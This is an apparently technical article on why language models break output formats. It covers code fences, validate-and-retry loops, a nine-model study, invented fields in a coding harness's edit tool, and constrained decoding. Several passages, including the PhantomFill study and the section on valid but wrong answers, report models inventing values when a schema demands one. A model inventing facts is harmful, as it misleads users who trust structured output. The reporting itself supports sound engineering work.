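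These rates come from prompts designed to cause the problem. On 248 real requests from public chat logs, 16 models broke the boundaries in only 2.0% of answers. The rate was 17.5% when a model wrapped its whole answer in a fence and 0.8% when it did not. In one of these cases, a user asked for a presentation in a Markdown file, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped the whole file in three backticks. A standard extraction program recovered about half of the slides, then stopped in the middle of a code example without giving an error message.

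JSON avoids this problem because its opening and closing braces are different characters. All 16 models produced valid JSON in every nesting test. Removing the fence around config.yaml is safe because the file itself contains no fences, but a YAML or JSON file that stores Markdown in a field needs more care.

### What an instruction cannot do

An instruction changes probabilities and guarantees nothing. It adds tokens to the prompt, and those tokens make a fence less likely:

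    P(fence | prompt and ban) < P(fence | prompt)

The probability on the left side can be very small, but plain generation does not make it zero. Suppose a model told not to add fences still adds one in 2% of answers. If the errors are independent, the chance that 100 edited files are all clean is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Always choosing the most probable token does not solve this, because that token may be a backtick. Galeone and colleagues ran their models this way, and Gemma fenced every answer until the prompt changed.

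An instruction also can't supply a missing fact. Telling Gemini 3 Flash to use only correct page numbers would not have given it the right ones for the McAuley and Leskovec paper. An instruction to leave unknown fields empty is more useful because it gives the model an alternative to guessing, but it works only as well as the model can identify which facts it lacks. Even when the model produces the right information, a format rule doesn't ensure that it goes in the right field. Some of AloLab's remaining failures were valid JSON objects with the right result in `reasoning` and a wrong number in `answer`.

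When an instruction fails, the user gets no warning. An answer wrapped in a code fence is returned just like a clean one, and an invented page number looks like a real one. Asking the model to check its own work has mixed results. When Li and colleagues had models review their answers in a second call, scores rose for 11 of 14 models on IFEval but fell for 10 of 14 on the harder ComplexBench.

Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, measured how often such a review catches an error. They trained Qwen3-32B to draft an answer, compare it with the rules and revise it if necessary. Of 631 drafts that broke a rule, the model flagged and revised only 18%, and 62% of those revisions succeeded. The review therefore repaired about

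    0.18 × 0.62 ≈ 11%

of the faulty drafts. An ordinary program can detect every answer that starts with a backtick.

### Training the model to follow format rules

Developers who can retrain a model can also make rule-following part of the training. Fu and colleagues tried a simple version during reinforcement learning on mathematics, giving a small extra reward for using the markers that separate the reasoning trace from the answer. Qwen2.5-7B then followed all the rules in 14.5% of its MathIF answers, up from 10.5% without the extra reward, though its mathematics score fell from 28.4% to 24.8%. The reward made little difference to two other models, which already specialised in mathematics.

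The November 2026 study by Yakovleva and colleagues used more precise feedback. Reinforcement learning usually gives a whole attempt one score, which doesn't identify the token where the model broke the rule. Imitating a complete correct trace has the opposite drawback, since it trains the model to copy every incidental choice of wording. The researchers instead corrected the model's own traces:

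1. The model starts to solve a problem under an instruction such as "reason in Chinese" or "write the reasoning as JSON".
2. An editor, either a script or GPT-5, finds the first place where the trace breaks the instruction and replaces as little text as possible.
3. The model continues from the corrected text, and the editor repeats the check until the trace complies.
4. Training raises the probability of the corrected tokens. A separate term keeps the rest of the trace close to what the original model would write.

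The corrections averaged fewer than two tokens each. If s is the text up to an error and y* is the correction, training minimises the average of

    −log P(y* | s)

so the model learns what it should have written at the point where it went wrong. One version used a fixed set of corrections, and the other generated new ones as the model improved. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B, in percent.

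| Training | Followed instructions of the trained kinds | Followed new kinds of instruction | Solved olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| Imitating the full corrected traces | 40 | 5 | 61 |
| Imitating full traces from GPT-5 | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| Reinforcement learning | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Minimal edits, fixed set | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Minimal edits, renewed during training | 97 | 34 | 59 |

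Imitating GPT-5 also produced high compliance, but it lowered the model's olympiad mathematics score by 18 percentage points. Reinforcement learning produced 0% compliance with the instruction to reason in JSON. The untrained model had also scored 0%, so there were probably few or no successful attempts to reward. Minimal edits raised compliance with that instruction to 95%.

These instructions apply to the reasoning trace, which a program that reads the edited file never uses. The draft-and-review experiment is more relevant because its rules applied to the final answer. On prompts with a single rule of a kind used in training, compliance rose from 85% to 96%. On other kinds of rule, it went from 93% to 91%, a difference too small to be meaningful. If a company has access to the model's weights and always edits the same type of file, it could therefore benefit from training on that file's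 rules, but it should not expect the improvement to carry over to another format.

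## Validating the output and retrying: a study of nine models

Instructions and training make a clean answer more likely, but the software that receives the answer can also check it and ask for another. Developers who need structured data from a model commonly use a validate-and-retry loop:

1. The prompt states the schema and asks for JSON only.
2. The model replies.
3. A parser turns the reply into data, or reports that it can't.
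4. A validator checks the data against the schema.
5. If the reply fails either test, the software adds the error message to the conversation and asks again, up to a fixed number of times.

Spring (2026) built this loop into Spring AI 2.0, a framework for adding language models to applications. Developers turn it on with a single setting. According to Spring's documentation, the default is three attempts, and the model receives the specific error before the second. The error helps only if it describes what is wrong with the answer, and a code fence can prevent that.

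### 3,997 attempts at three small tasks

For *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) ran the validate-and-retry loop with nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026 and kept every reply. The study tested extraction into JSON, not file editing, so no model had an existing file to preserve. The results are still relevant to editing because an edited JSON file has to pass the same kinds of parser and schema checks.

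Each run processed one general or financial question in three steps. The model first listed the people, places and other entities in the question, each with an identifier such as `manchester_united`. It then wrote facts about them, and finally gave an answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. Each step had its own schema and allowed up to three retries. Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against declared rules, validated the output.

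Most of the rules applied to a single field. For example, an identifier had to start with a lower-case letter and have 3 to 31 characters, and a note on how well the facts covered the question could have at most 250 characters. Other rules were cross-field checks, which compare one field with another. The field `fact_count` had to equal the number of facts in the list, and a confidence of 0.9 had to have the label "high". A ledger allows a check of this kind because the amounts in each transaction must add up to zero. That check would catch a $48 payment that became $84 on one line, but not if it changed on both lines.

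Of the 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed (28.2%). A program that Verma wrote gave each failure one label:

| Main problem | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence around the JSON | 681 | 60.5% |
| Length limit broken | 263 | 23.4% |
| Identifier in the wrong form | 126 | 11.2% |
| Schema returned instead of data | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value not on the allowed list | 8 | 0.7% |
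| Other parsing error | 1 | 0.1% |

(The last case was an empty answer from Claude Sonnet 5, which had apparently used all 4,096 of its output tokens before it wrote any text.)

The prompt had told the models to use "no markdown code fences", but two of them did so anyway. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 640 of the fenced failures and Sonnet 5 for the other 41. Haiku also had 878 of the 1,126 failures overall, and without it the failure rate was 9.3%. The results for single models are therefore more useful than the total:

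| Model | Attempts that failed | Most common problem | Share of its failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | code fence | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | code fence | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | schema returned | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | length limit | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | identifier | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | identifier | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | length limit | 76.9% |
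| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | identifier | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | identifier | 88.9% |

GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini failed at similar rates but for three different reasons, and code that removes fences would help none of them. Newer models do not always produce fewer fences. Sonnet 4.6 had no failures caused by fences in 502 attempts, while its successor Sonnet 5 regularly failed because of them, and Claude Fable 5 still added them in GitKraken's test. The last four models in the table had only 9 to 14 failures each, so their shares are very uncertain.

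Verma was also the only person who checked the program's labels. Verma agreed with 140 of 144 labels in a first check, when they were visible, and with 69 of 100 in a later blind check. The low blind figure matters less than it might seem to, because in 18 of the 31 disagreements Verma could not confirm by reading that a field was too long, which a program can determine exactly by counting characters. Detecting a fence is also mechanical. But no second person has tested whether the categories themselves are clear.

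### How a fence hides an over-long field

Suppose a model returns this at the second step. The example is constructed, with the long texts shortened:

    ```json
    {
      "facts": [ (two facts) ],
      "fact_count": 3,
      "coverage_notes": "(280 characters of text)"
    }
    ```

The answer has a code fence, a note that is 30 characters too long, and a count that doesn't match the list. The parser stops at the first backtick and reports invalid JSON. Without parsed data, the validator cannot measure the note or count the facts, so the retry message omits both errors.

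An example in Pydantic's documentation shows the same effect on a smaller scale. A field must contain a JSON list of whole numbers. If the input is `[a, b]`, Pydantic reports only one error, that the text isn't valid JSON. If the input is `["a", "b"]`, the text parses, and Pydantic reports two errors, one for each item that isn't a number.

Once the text parses, the validator can report several problems together, because Pydantic's *Error Handling* explains that one exception contains all the errors found. However, Verma's cross-field checks ran only after each individual field had passed. In the example above, the loop would therefore report the fence first, the long note on the second attempt, and the wrong count on the third. Even if the model fixed each problem on the first try, it would need all three retries.

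To find out how often this happened, Verma removed the fences from the 681 stored answers and validated them again. Only 327 (48.0%) passed. Of the 354 that failed, 327 broke a length limit, 26 had an identifier in the wrong form and one lacked a required field. Including these hidden cases raises the number of length problems from 263 to 590, almost as common as fences.

Verma found no violations of the cross-field checks in the 2,875 attempts that reached them. That is encouraging, but another 1,122 attempts failed before those checks, and their counts and labels may have been worse.

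### Claude Haiku 4.5 in the loop

Haiku shows most clearly what the loop can repair. Its 166 runs included 475 steps, and all 475 first attempts failed because every one had a fence. Verma's totals give the following path through the retries:

| Attempt | Steps attempted | Passed | Failed with a fence | Failed without a fence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 475 | 0 | 475 | 0 |
| Second | 475 | 240 | 165 | 70 |
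| Third | 235 | 91 | 0 | 144 |
| Fourth | 144 | 120 | 0 | 24 |

The loop repaired 451 of the 475 steps. Every failure on the third and fourth attempts was due to a broken length limit, including those in the 24 steps that never passed. In all 24, the JSON inside the first attempt's code fence had already exceeded the limit on the same field. For 23 of them, the first two error messages covered only invalid JSON, and the length problem first appeared in the third, when the model had one attempt left.

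A few lines of code to remove the fence could have replaced many of these calls. Removing it would have made 261 of the 475 first attempts valid, slightly more than the 240 that passed after the model tried again. The gain would have varied by step. Without fences, 144 of 166 lists of entities passed, but only 21 of 166 sets of facts did, where the length limits caused the most trouble.

Retries also take time and cost money. A run needs at least three model calls, one for each step. Haiku finished 142 of its 166 runs, and Verma counted an average of 9.36 calls per finished run, including the calls made in runs that failed.

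### A small comparison of prompts

Verma also tried two stronger prompts with Haiku on the general questions. One repeated the ban on fences several times and warned that the system would reject any response starting with backticks. The other kept the original ban and added an example of a correct answer and one of a fenced answer. The table gives percentages of all attempts, including retries.

| | Original prompt | Repeated ban | Two examples |
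|---|---|---|---|
| Code fence | 49.0 | 33.9 | 25.0 |
| Length limit, as labelled | 14.4 | 16.4 | 22.7 |
| Length limit, including hidden cases | 37.8 | 30.2 | 36.9 |
| All failures | 64.9 | 52.4 | 50.0 |

With the examples, fences fell from 49% to 25% of attempts and total failures from 65% to 50%. Labelled length failures rose from 14% to 23% because removing the fences made existing length problems visible. When hidden cases are included, length failures stayed at about 37%. Anyone who compares prompts by their error logs could mistake such a rise for evidence that the new prompt made the model write longer fields.

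Verma warns against using these results to choose a prompt. Each new prompt had only 30 runs, compared with 134 for the original. The new runs came after the original ones instead of alternating with them, and the questions were not matched.

The fall in fences is probably still real, though how much each new prompt helps is less certain. The prompt with examples produced 44 fenced answers in total, and its 30 runs included about 90 first attempts, so at least half of those first attempts had no fence. With the original prompt, every first attempt had a fence, in every batch and on both sets of questions.

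### When the schema is the problem

Some replies failed because they slightly exceeded a limit. Sonnet 4.6 broke a length limit 18 times. Eight of its notes had 251 to 315 characters when the limit was 250, and nine of its answers had 417 to 500 when the limit was 400. Verma raised the limits and validated the same stored replies again. All 18 then passed, and the model's failures fell from 28 to 10.

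Raising a limit is the right fix only if the limit was arbitrary. If a database column can hold at most 250 characters, for example, the text has to be shorter. Verma recommends measuring how long the models' answers usually are before setting a limit, which would at least reveal the conflict in advance.

The identifier rule caused a less obvious problem. One GPT-5.6 model returned `888_7th_avenue` for a street address, a sensible identifier that the rule rejected because it starts with a digit. When Verma changed the rule to allow digits at the start, that error disappeared in two GPT-5.6 models. Some identifiers still failed because they had more than 31 characters. The rule checked length and permitted characters with one pattern, so the validator reported both problems as a pattern mismatch. With a separate length rule, the developer and the model could see which problem to fix.

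### A validator that returns every violation

Verma recommends removing the fence, validating what remains and recording any violation that the fence had hidden. The pseudocode below does this. Unlike Verma's validator, it also runs the cross-field checks even when an unrelated field has failed.

    function check(reply, schema, cross_checks):
        text = reply without surrounding blank space
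        fenced = (text starts with a code fence)
        if fenced:
            remove the opening fence line and the final closing fence

        data, error = parse(text)
        if error:
            return no data, [error], fenced

        violations = all field errors in data under schema
        for each rule in cross_checks:
            if data has usable values for the fields in rule:
                add any violation of rule to violations

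        return data, violations, fenced

    function ask(task, schema, cross_checks, retries):
        messages = [schema and format rules, task]
        repeat up to 1 + retries times:
            reply = model(messages)
            data, violations, fenced = check(reply, schema, cross_checks)
            log reply, violations and fenced
            if violations is empty:
                return data
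            add reply and all violations to messages
        return failure

In the constructed example, `check` would report the long note and the wrong count after the first attempt, so all three retries would be available to fix them. A fence alone no longer causes a retry, but the log still records it, so a developer can tell whether a new prompt or model produces more fences.

The code removes the fence at the end of the reply instead of searching for the first closing fence. This avoids the problem with the Markdown setup guide, which was cut short at a fence inside the file. If the text still doesn't parse, the function can return only the parsing error, because it has no data to check.

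When `ask` returns failure, the calling program should leave the old file in place and tell the user. Even when it succeeds, the result may be missing records that the schema doesn't require, and only a comparison with the old file can detect this. Constrained decoding could prevent many of the format errors during generation, but it cannot enforce cross-field checks, so a validator is still useful.

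### What to tell the model after a failure

Verma advises basing the retry message on the reply without its fence, so that the message includes the hidden problem at once. This advice would have changed 354 of the 1,101 retry messages in the study (32.2%), but Verma did not test a version of the loop that used it.

The counts for Haiku weakly suggest that accurate error messages help. Before the third attempt, most of the messages were only about invalid JSON, and 91 of 235 steps then passed (39%). Before the fourth, all 144 remaining steps had just received a message about a length limit, and 120 passed (83%). The difference may not come from the messages, because the two groups contained different cases and the model had had more tries by the fourth attempt. An accurate message is also not always enough, since GPT-4o mini used up its retries on one answer even though each error message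 included the pattern that the identifier had to match.

A separate experiment tested the content of the message directly. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, had two small open models play 50 short text adventures. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and a program ran it and reported the first command that the game did not allow. The model had four calls to produce a winning plan. The researchers varied what the error message contained:

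| Error message | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of the invalid command | 28% of games won | 16% |
| Its location and text | 36% | 18% |
| Its location and text, and the allowed commands | 72% | 58% |

Most of the gain came from the list of allowed commands. The same information worked about as well in ordinary prose (70% of games won) as in JSON (58%). In a subset of 15 games with the basic message, neither model won more games when the limit was raised from four calls to eight.

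Planning moves in a game is different from editing a file, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But a validator can apply the same idea by listing the permitted values in the error when a field has a fixed set of them, or by giving the limit and the current length when a note is too long. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, report a similar result from a very small test, in which naming the fix raised successful repairs at the first request from 5 of 10 to 10 of 10.

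Retries are less useful when the fault lies outside the model's answer. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of connecting GPT-4o mini to an application. In a pilot with 25 tasks, allowing retries raised the average number of calls in three of the six from 1 to between 1.6 and 2.2, but no more answers passed. The connecting software may have caused the failures, in which case asking the model again could not fix them.

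### Valid answers that are wrong

Verma did not test whether the content was true. In the second step, even an invented fact passed if it had 10 to 400 characters and an identifier in the right form. The retries therefore repaired only the form of the 451 steps. According to *The Constraint Tax* (2026), retrying after a parsing error helps with invalid JSON but does not fix wrong answers in valid JSON.

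Such answers are common. Shapiro and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini extract details from artificial invoices and complaints. Of 1,194 answers that satisfied the schema, an automatic scorer flagged 642 for differences from the expected values. Nobody had yet confirmed the flags by hand, so some of the differences may be harmless. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested could produce valid JSON, but the best accuracy for the values in it was 83.0% for text sources, 67.2% for images and 23.7% for audio.

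*An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes a database of solar-cell research whose software uses both kinds of check. The software allows up to three retries when extracted data does not fit the schema. It also runs separate automated checks, because a model can invent a plausible number or misread a complicated article.

A schema can encourage invention by requiring a value that the source doesn't contain. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave models a social media post with 12,400 likes but no visible replies and asked how people had reacted. When GPT-5.5 could answer in prose, it invented a reaction in 2% of trials. When a JSON schema required it to choose a sentiment, it invented one in all 40 trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the same form all 40 times and explained in prose that the evidence was missing. A validate-and-retry loop would reject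 this honest answer as a format error and prompt the model again, which might push it to invent a value, though Usman did not test retries.

Adding "insufficient evidence" as a permitted value reduced GPT-5.5's inventions to zero. It helped much less with nine open models, which still invented a reaction in 60–100% of trials, so a developer needs to test whether a particular model uses the option. The type of field also matters. When Usman asked GPT-5.5 about a support call with no transcript, it always invented the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a list, but never a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field. A bibliography schema that requires page numbers in the form 539–547 likewise gives a model no way to show that it doesn't know them. If the schema also accepts an empty value, the model can leave the pages out and still pass validation.

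## Invented fields in a file-editing tool, and constrained decoding

A model can also invent fields in the instruction that tells a harness how to change a file. In *Better Models* (July 2026), Ronacher described such a case involving Pi, a small coding harness. In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (2025), Zechner gives trouble with tool calls in other harnesses as one reason for building Pi.

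Pi's edit tool replaces quoted passages. To change the port in config.yaml, a model would call it with these arguments:

    {
      "path": "config.yaml",
      "edits": [
        {
          "oldText": "port: 8080",
          "newText": "port: 443"
        }
      ]
    }

The next call is invalid because its edit has a third field, which Pi's schema does not include:

    {
      "path": "config.yaml",
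      "edits": [
        {
          "oldText": "port: 8080",
          "newText": "port: 443",
          "requireUnique": true
        }
      ]
    }

Both examples are constructed, but `requireUnique` is one of the fields that Ronacher found. Others included `matchCase`, `in_file`, `notes`, `cost` and `oldText2`. In the invalid calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct to the byte, but Pi rejected the calls and requested retries because the model had added invented fields.

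Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 made this error, while older Claude models did not. Ronacher had expected the opposite trend, because Claude Opus 4.5 had adapted very well to unfamiliar edit tools.

Verma's study of nine models included both affected models, but it could not have detected the error because its validator used Pydantic's default setting, which ignores extra fields.

### A tool call is generated text

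A model does not run a tool itself. It generates text that other software interprets as a request to run one:

1. The harness sends the provider the conversation and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema.
2. The provider's server combines all of this into one long prompt, with special markers between the parts.
3. The model generates its reply token by token. If it generates the marker that opens a tool call, it continues with the tool's name and arguments.
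4. Software recognises the marker and passes the arguments to the harness.
5. The harness checks them, makes the edit and adds the result to the conversation.

Unless something restricts step 3, the schema is only more text in the prompt. Like an instruction not to use code fences, it makes the correct output likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Anthropic does not publish the exact format of its tool calls. From markers that have leaked into public text, Ronacher infers that the model writes a simple argument such as the path as plain text, but writes a list of edits as JSON. A replacement of several lines then becomes one long JSON string, with `\n` for every line break:

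    "newText": "server:\n  port: 443\n  host: 0.0.0.0"

After the closing quotation mark, the model has to generate either a closing brace, which ends the edit, or a comma, which leads to another field. Ronacher identifies this as the most uncertain point in the call, especially when the string before it is several hundred tokens long. After a comma, valid JSON requires another field, and the schema has no names left, so the model has to make one up.

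A call with several edits contains this choice several times. If the chance of a wrong comma were 7% each time, and the errors were independent, a call with three edits would fail with a probability of

    1 − 0.93^3 ≈ 0.20

### One developer's measurements

The error appeared only in some longer sessions, in which the model had read files, diagnosed a problem and written an edit of several lines. A fresh request to edit a file did not reproduce it. Ronacher eventually reproduced it with transcripts from another user, Petr Baudis. When Ronacher continued Baudis's session, about 20% of Opus 4.8's calls failed. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate, and turning on strict mode, Anthropic's name for constrained decoding of tool arguments, eliminated the failures.

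This is one developer's test of one user's session, and Ronacher doesn't report the number of runs. If the true failure rate were 20%, ten runs would all succeed about 11% of the time, and twenty about 1%. A tester would need roughly 200 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 20% to 10%. The strict mode result is easier to believe than the halving, because constrained decoding is designed to prevent this error.

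Ronacher does not explain why earlier reasoning would matter, but a later problem in Pi at least shows that old reasoning can affect the form of new output. According to Pi's *Changelog*, when a user switched models during a session, Pi used to send the first model's reasoning to the second as ordinary text. The second model could then start writing its own reasoning into the visible answer. Version 1.3.0 removes the old reasoning instead.

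The OpenAI Codex models Ronacher tried did not add fields, but GPT-5.6 was not yet available to test. Ronacher left out Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's safeguards might have switched the requests to Opus without notice.

### Did a tolerant harness teach the habit?

Ronacher's explanation starts with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. Its edit tool takes a file path, an old string, a new string and an optional `replace_all` flag, none of them nested. Claude Code is closed source, but Ronacher examined its client's compressed code and found that the client repairs many malformed calls. It accepts several names for the same argument, fixes broken character codes and silently drops unknown fields.

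If Anthropic trains its models by reinforcement learning in this harness or a copy of it, a call with an invented field would still complete the edit and earn the full reward. Training would therefore do little to discourage the invented field, and the same may be true of code fences.

Such training would also make one kind of edit call very familiar to the model. Ronacher guesses that Opus 4.8 has learned that an edit may end with one optional field. Pi's tool has no such field, so the model generates a plausible name each time. This would explain why Ronacher saw many different names.

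All of this is a hypothesis. Ronacher cannot see how Anthropic trains its models, and Anthropic may have added the repairs to Claude Code because its models were already making these errors. At least one of the invented names may also come from Pi. Pi's source code, as reproduced in abhimanyuaryan's *How to Build a Harness*, says `oldText` "Must be unique in the file", and `requireUnique` looks like an attempt to turn that rule into a setting. Fields such as `cost` have no such obvious source.

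The best test would train two copies of one model on the same editing tasks, one with a harness that drops unknown fields and the other with a harness that rejects them. If the first copy then invented more fields in Pi than the second, the tolerant harness would be a likely cause, but not if both did so equally often. Only Anthropic can run this test on Claude, but other researchers could run it on an open model.

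An easier test would be to continue the same stored session with several versions of the edit tool. If familiarity matters, Opus 4.8 should fail less often with Claude Code's field names and flat layout. If the model tends to add one optional field, allowing `replace_all` in Pi's schema should lead it to use that field in place of many of the invented ones. These results would show what the model has learned, but not whether it learned this from training with a tolerant harness.

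Willison (2026) repeated the hypothesis in *4th July 2026*, on the day Ronacher's post appeared, without new measurements. He noted that OpenAI's Codex edits files with a different tool, `apply_patch`, which OpenAI has trained its models to use. He asked whether harnesses like Pi should therefore offer several edit tools and choose one to suit each model. That would keep calls close to those each model was trained on, but the developers would have to maintain and test every version. No comparable test of later models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, appears to have been published.

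### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding acts on the tokens while the model generates them, so it prevents an invalid call whatever made it likely. Before generation starts, software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid output. It then repeats four steps for each token:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software works out which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all the others to zero.
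3. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.
4. It picks a token from those that remain and updates its position in the grammar.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, give a formula for this. Let P(t | x) be the model's probability for token t after the text x, and let V(t) be 1 if the grammar allows t and 0 if it does not. The new probability is

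    P′(t | x) = P(t | x) × V(t) / Σ P(u | x) × V(u), summed over all tokens u

In Pi's edit tool, the critical point comes just after the closing quotation mark of `newText`. The model has already written both permitted fields, so the grammar forbids a comma. It allows a closing brace, or a line break before one. With constructed probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | New probability |
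|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brace | 0.76 | yes | 0.95 |
| Line break | 0.04 | yes | 0.05 |
| Comma | 0.19 | no | 0 |
| Anything else | 0.01 | no | 0 |

The allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.80, so the brace's probability becomes 0.76 / 0.80 = 0.95. The constraint prevents the model from starting an extra field, which it would otherwise do in 19% of cases. An instruction in the prompt can only reduce that percentage.

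The software must keep track of its position in the grammar, and Verma cites two common designs for this. A finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of positions and a set of allowed moves between them, is enough for simple patterns such as the form of an identifier. Nested JSON needs a pushdown automaton, which also keeps a list of the brackets that are still open. A single token can contain both a quotation mark and a comma, so the software has to check the whole text of each token against the grammar.

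The software also has to know where the constrained part begins. In one solution Ronacher describes, OpenAI's open gpt-oss models generate a marker before a tool's arguments to show that JSON follows. The software can then apply the grammar after the marker and leave any reasoning trace before it as free text.

### A mask that looks one token ahead

Constrained decoding can change which valid answer the model gives. Lee and colleagues explain that it removes tokens that would immediately break the grammar, but does not account for how likely the model is to complete a valid answer.

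Suppose a schema permits two server names, `web-1` and `mail-1`, and the model would otherwise answer with these probabilities:

- `web-2`, which the schema forbids: 60%
- `mail-1`: 30%
- `web-1`: 10%

The model assigns `mail-1` three times the probability of `web-1`, the only other permitted answer. But if the names start with the tokens "web" and "mail", "web" has a probability of 70%, and the grammar allows it because `web-1` is valid. After "web", the only valid ending is "-1". The model therefore outputs `web-1` 70% of the time, rather than the 25% implied by its relative probabilities for the two valid answers. The call parses and satisfies the schema, but the harness may edit the wrong server.

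Other methods try to sample complete valid answers in the model's own proportions. Lee and colleagues note that doing this exactly is impractical, so these methods use approximations. (They also find that, in open models, the request for a format lowers accuracy more than the constraint does.)

This bias affects some fields more than others. By the time Pi's extra comma appears, the model has already written the whole edit, and the only valid continuation is to close it. The risk is greater when the model must choose from a list that doesn't include its most likely value.

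### Strict mode and its exceptions

Providers' earlier safeguards did not prevent invented fields. OpenAI's JSON mode produced valid JSON but did not guarantee that it fit a particular schema, so it would have allowed `requireUnique`. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* announced a feature that also enforces the developer's schema. Anthropic released a test version of its own structured outputs feature in November 2025 and made it generally available in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025).

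To use it for a tool, a developer adds `strict: true` to the tool's definition. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* promises that the tool's name will be valid and its arguments will match the schema. For example, a booking tool that requires a whole number of passengers will receive 2 instead of the word "two". For Pi's edits, the important part of the schema would be

    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
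        "oldText": {"type": "string"},
        "newText": {"type": "string"}
      },
      "required": ["oldText", "newText"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }

The last line forbids any field that the schema does not list. The setting doesn't make the model call the tool. Likewise, according to *Strict tool calling*, the documentation for mistral.rs, an open-source program that runs models, its strict mode constrains the arguments only if the model calls the tool.

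Pi's developers had already tried to reduce invalid calls by changing the schema. In March 2026, Pi made the list of edits the only accepted form, because models had been mixing it with an older form for single edits. An August release added strict schemas as an experiment and let the tool accept a single edit outside a list. Version 0.86.0 turned on a setting called "strict-prefer" by default for the edit tool and four others. The name suggests that Pi uses constrained decoding where it can and ordinary calls elsewhere. The release notes don't include failure rates from before or after the change.

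Even with strict mode, a harness should check what it receives. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* promises that responses will always follow the schema, but Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists three exceptions:

- The model may refuse a request for safety reasons, and the refusal takes precedence over the schema.
- The output may reach its token limit and stop partway through.
- A value from a fixed list may come back with different capital letters, without any error.

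The token limit matters most for file editing, because replacement text can be long. Anthropic's API response includes the reason the model stopped, so a harness can discard a truncated call before it changes the file.

### Rules that the schema cannot enforce

A provider has to compile every schema, and complicated ones can take too long. Anthropic currently limits each request to 20 strict tools, with at most 24 optional fields and 16 fields that accept more than one type across all its strict schemas. Compilation stops after 180 seconds, and a request can fail before then if the compiled grammar is too large. Each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar, since ten independent optional fields can be present or absent in 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. Ronacher suspects that these limits are why Claude Code does not use strict mode. Pi's edit tool has no optional fields, so its schema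 is easy to compile.

Other providers give less precise limits. A post on Google's developer forum, *Please document allowed schema complexity*, quotes a warning in the Gemini documentation that the service may reject very large or deeply nested schemas, and complains that developers have to find the limit by trial and error.

Support for individual rules also varies. Verma cites a 2025 test that ran six constrained decoding programs on about ten thousand real schemas and found large differences in the features the programs supported. Anthropic supports lists of permitted values and simple text patterns, but not minimum and maximum values for numbers or limits on text length.

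The constructed schema for config.yaml requires a port from 1 to 65535, but Anthropic's constrained decoding could enforce only that the port is a whole number. If a developer includes the range in a raw schema, the request fails with an error. Most of Anthropic's programming libraries avoid this by moving the range into the field's description, where it becomes an instruction to the model. Some also check the finished answer against the original range, so a port of 70000 would pass during decoding but fail that check.

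The same gap would have limited how much constrained decoding could help in Verma's study, because Anthropic's version could not have enforced the length limits that caused most of the hidden failures. JSON Schema also has no equivalent of Verma's cross-field checks.

A provider can also ignore a rule without reporting an error. A February 2026 comparison by dottxt, a company that provides structured output, reported that Gemini silently ignored schema properties it did not support. A developer could then wrongly believe that decoding enforces a rule. A simple test is to send a few requests likely to make the model break each rule.

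Anthropic's version of constrained decoding requires the schema to name every field in advance, which is awkward for a settings file in which users choose their own keys. Its documentation suggests a list of key and value pairs instead, which another program would have to convert back. The output also places required fields before optional ones. If a model rewrites a whole JSON file, fields can move even when their values stay the same, and a comparison of the two versions will show changes that nobody requested. Making every field required avoids this.

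Anthropic constrains only JSON. When a model edits YAML through Pi's tool, the new YAML sits inside a JSON string, and the grammar accepts any properly escaped text there, including `port 443`, which is missing its colon. Ronacher mentions that OpenAI also lets developers supply their own grammar for custom tools, so developers who can write suitable rules could extend the guarantee to other formats.

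### The right shape for the wrong edit

Strict mode would accept this edit to config.yaml:

    {
      "oldText": "host: localhost",
      "newText": "port: 443"
    }

The edit has exactly the two required fields, but it would delete the host and leave the file with two ports. If the file did not contain `host: localhost`, the harness could reject the edit because the quoted text would match nothing. The schema can't provide that check because it describes the arguments and has no information about the file.

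A constraint can also remove a useful warning. In Usman's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that the evidence was missing. A model can't do this if a grammar covers the whole answer and requires one of a few sentiments, unless the allowed values include one for missing evidence.

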